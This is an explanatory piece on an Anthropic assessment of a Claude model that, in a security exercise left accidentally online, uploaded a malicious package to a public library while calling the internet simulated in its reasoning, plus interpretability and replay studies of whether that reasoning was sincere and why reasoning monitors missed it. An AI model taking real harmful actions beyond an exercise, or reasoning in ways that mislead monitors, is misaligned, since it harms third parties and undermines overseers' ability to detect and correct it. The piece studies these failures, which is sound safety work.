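In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, while repeatedly describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic first took this as the model's belief, but later wrote that it should not have made such a strong claim from the model's statements alone.

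The researchers used two interpretability tools to look for unspoken doubts. One describes activations in words, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions for which the model described its environment as simulated, the descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" were prominent internally at 11.6 percent of positions when the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. In 4 percent of the model's answers to later questions, the descriptions suggested that it was making excuses to continue. But the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may merely describe that text. Anthropic considers these results weakly suggestive and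 inconclusive on their own.

A different experiment gave clearer results without relying on the model's internal state, so an operator can act on them without knowing what the model believed. The researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

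The pragmatic reply works here because the researchers could check their predictions against what the model did. It works less well for the question of whether the model's reasoning was sincere. That question matters in practice because Anthropic found that monitors reading the written reasoning would have missed this incident, since the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A tool that detected unspoken doubt could have helped. But such a tool can't currently be calibrated the way a biosensor is, with known samples, because nobody has a set of known beliefs. Without one, its readings are useful only if there is independent reason to think the tool is correct about the model's parts.
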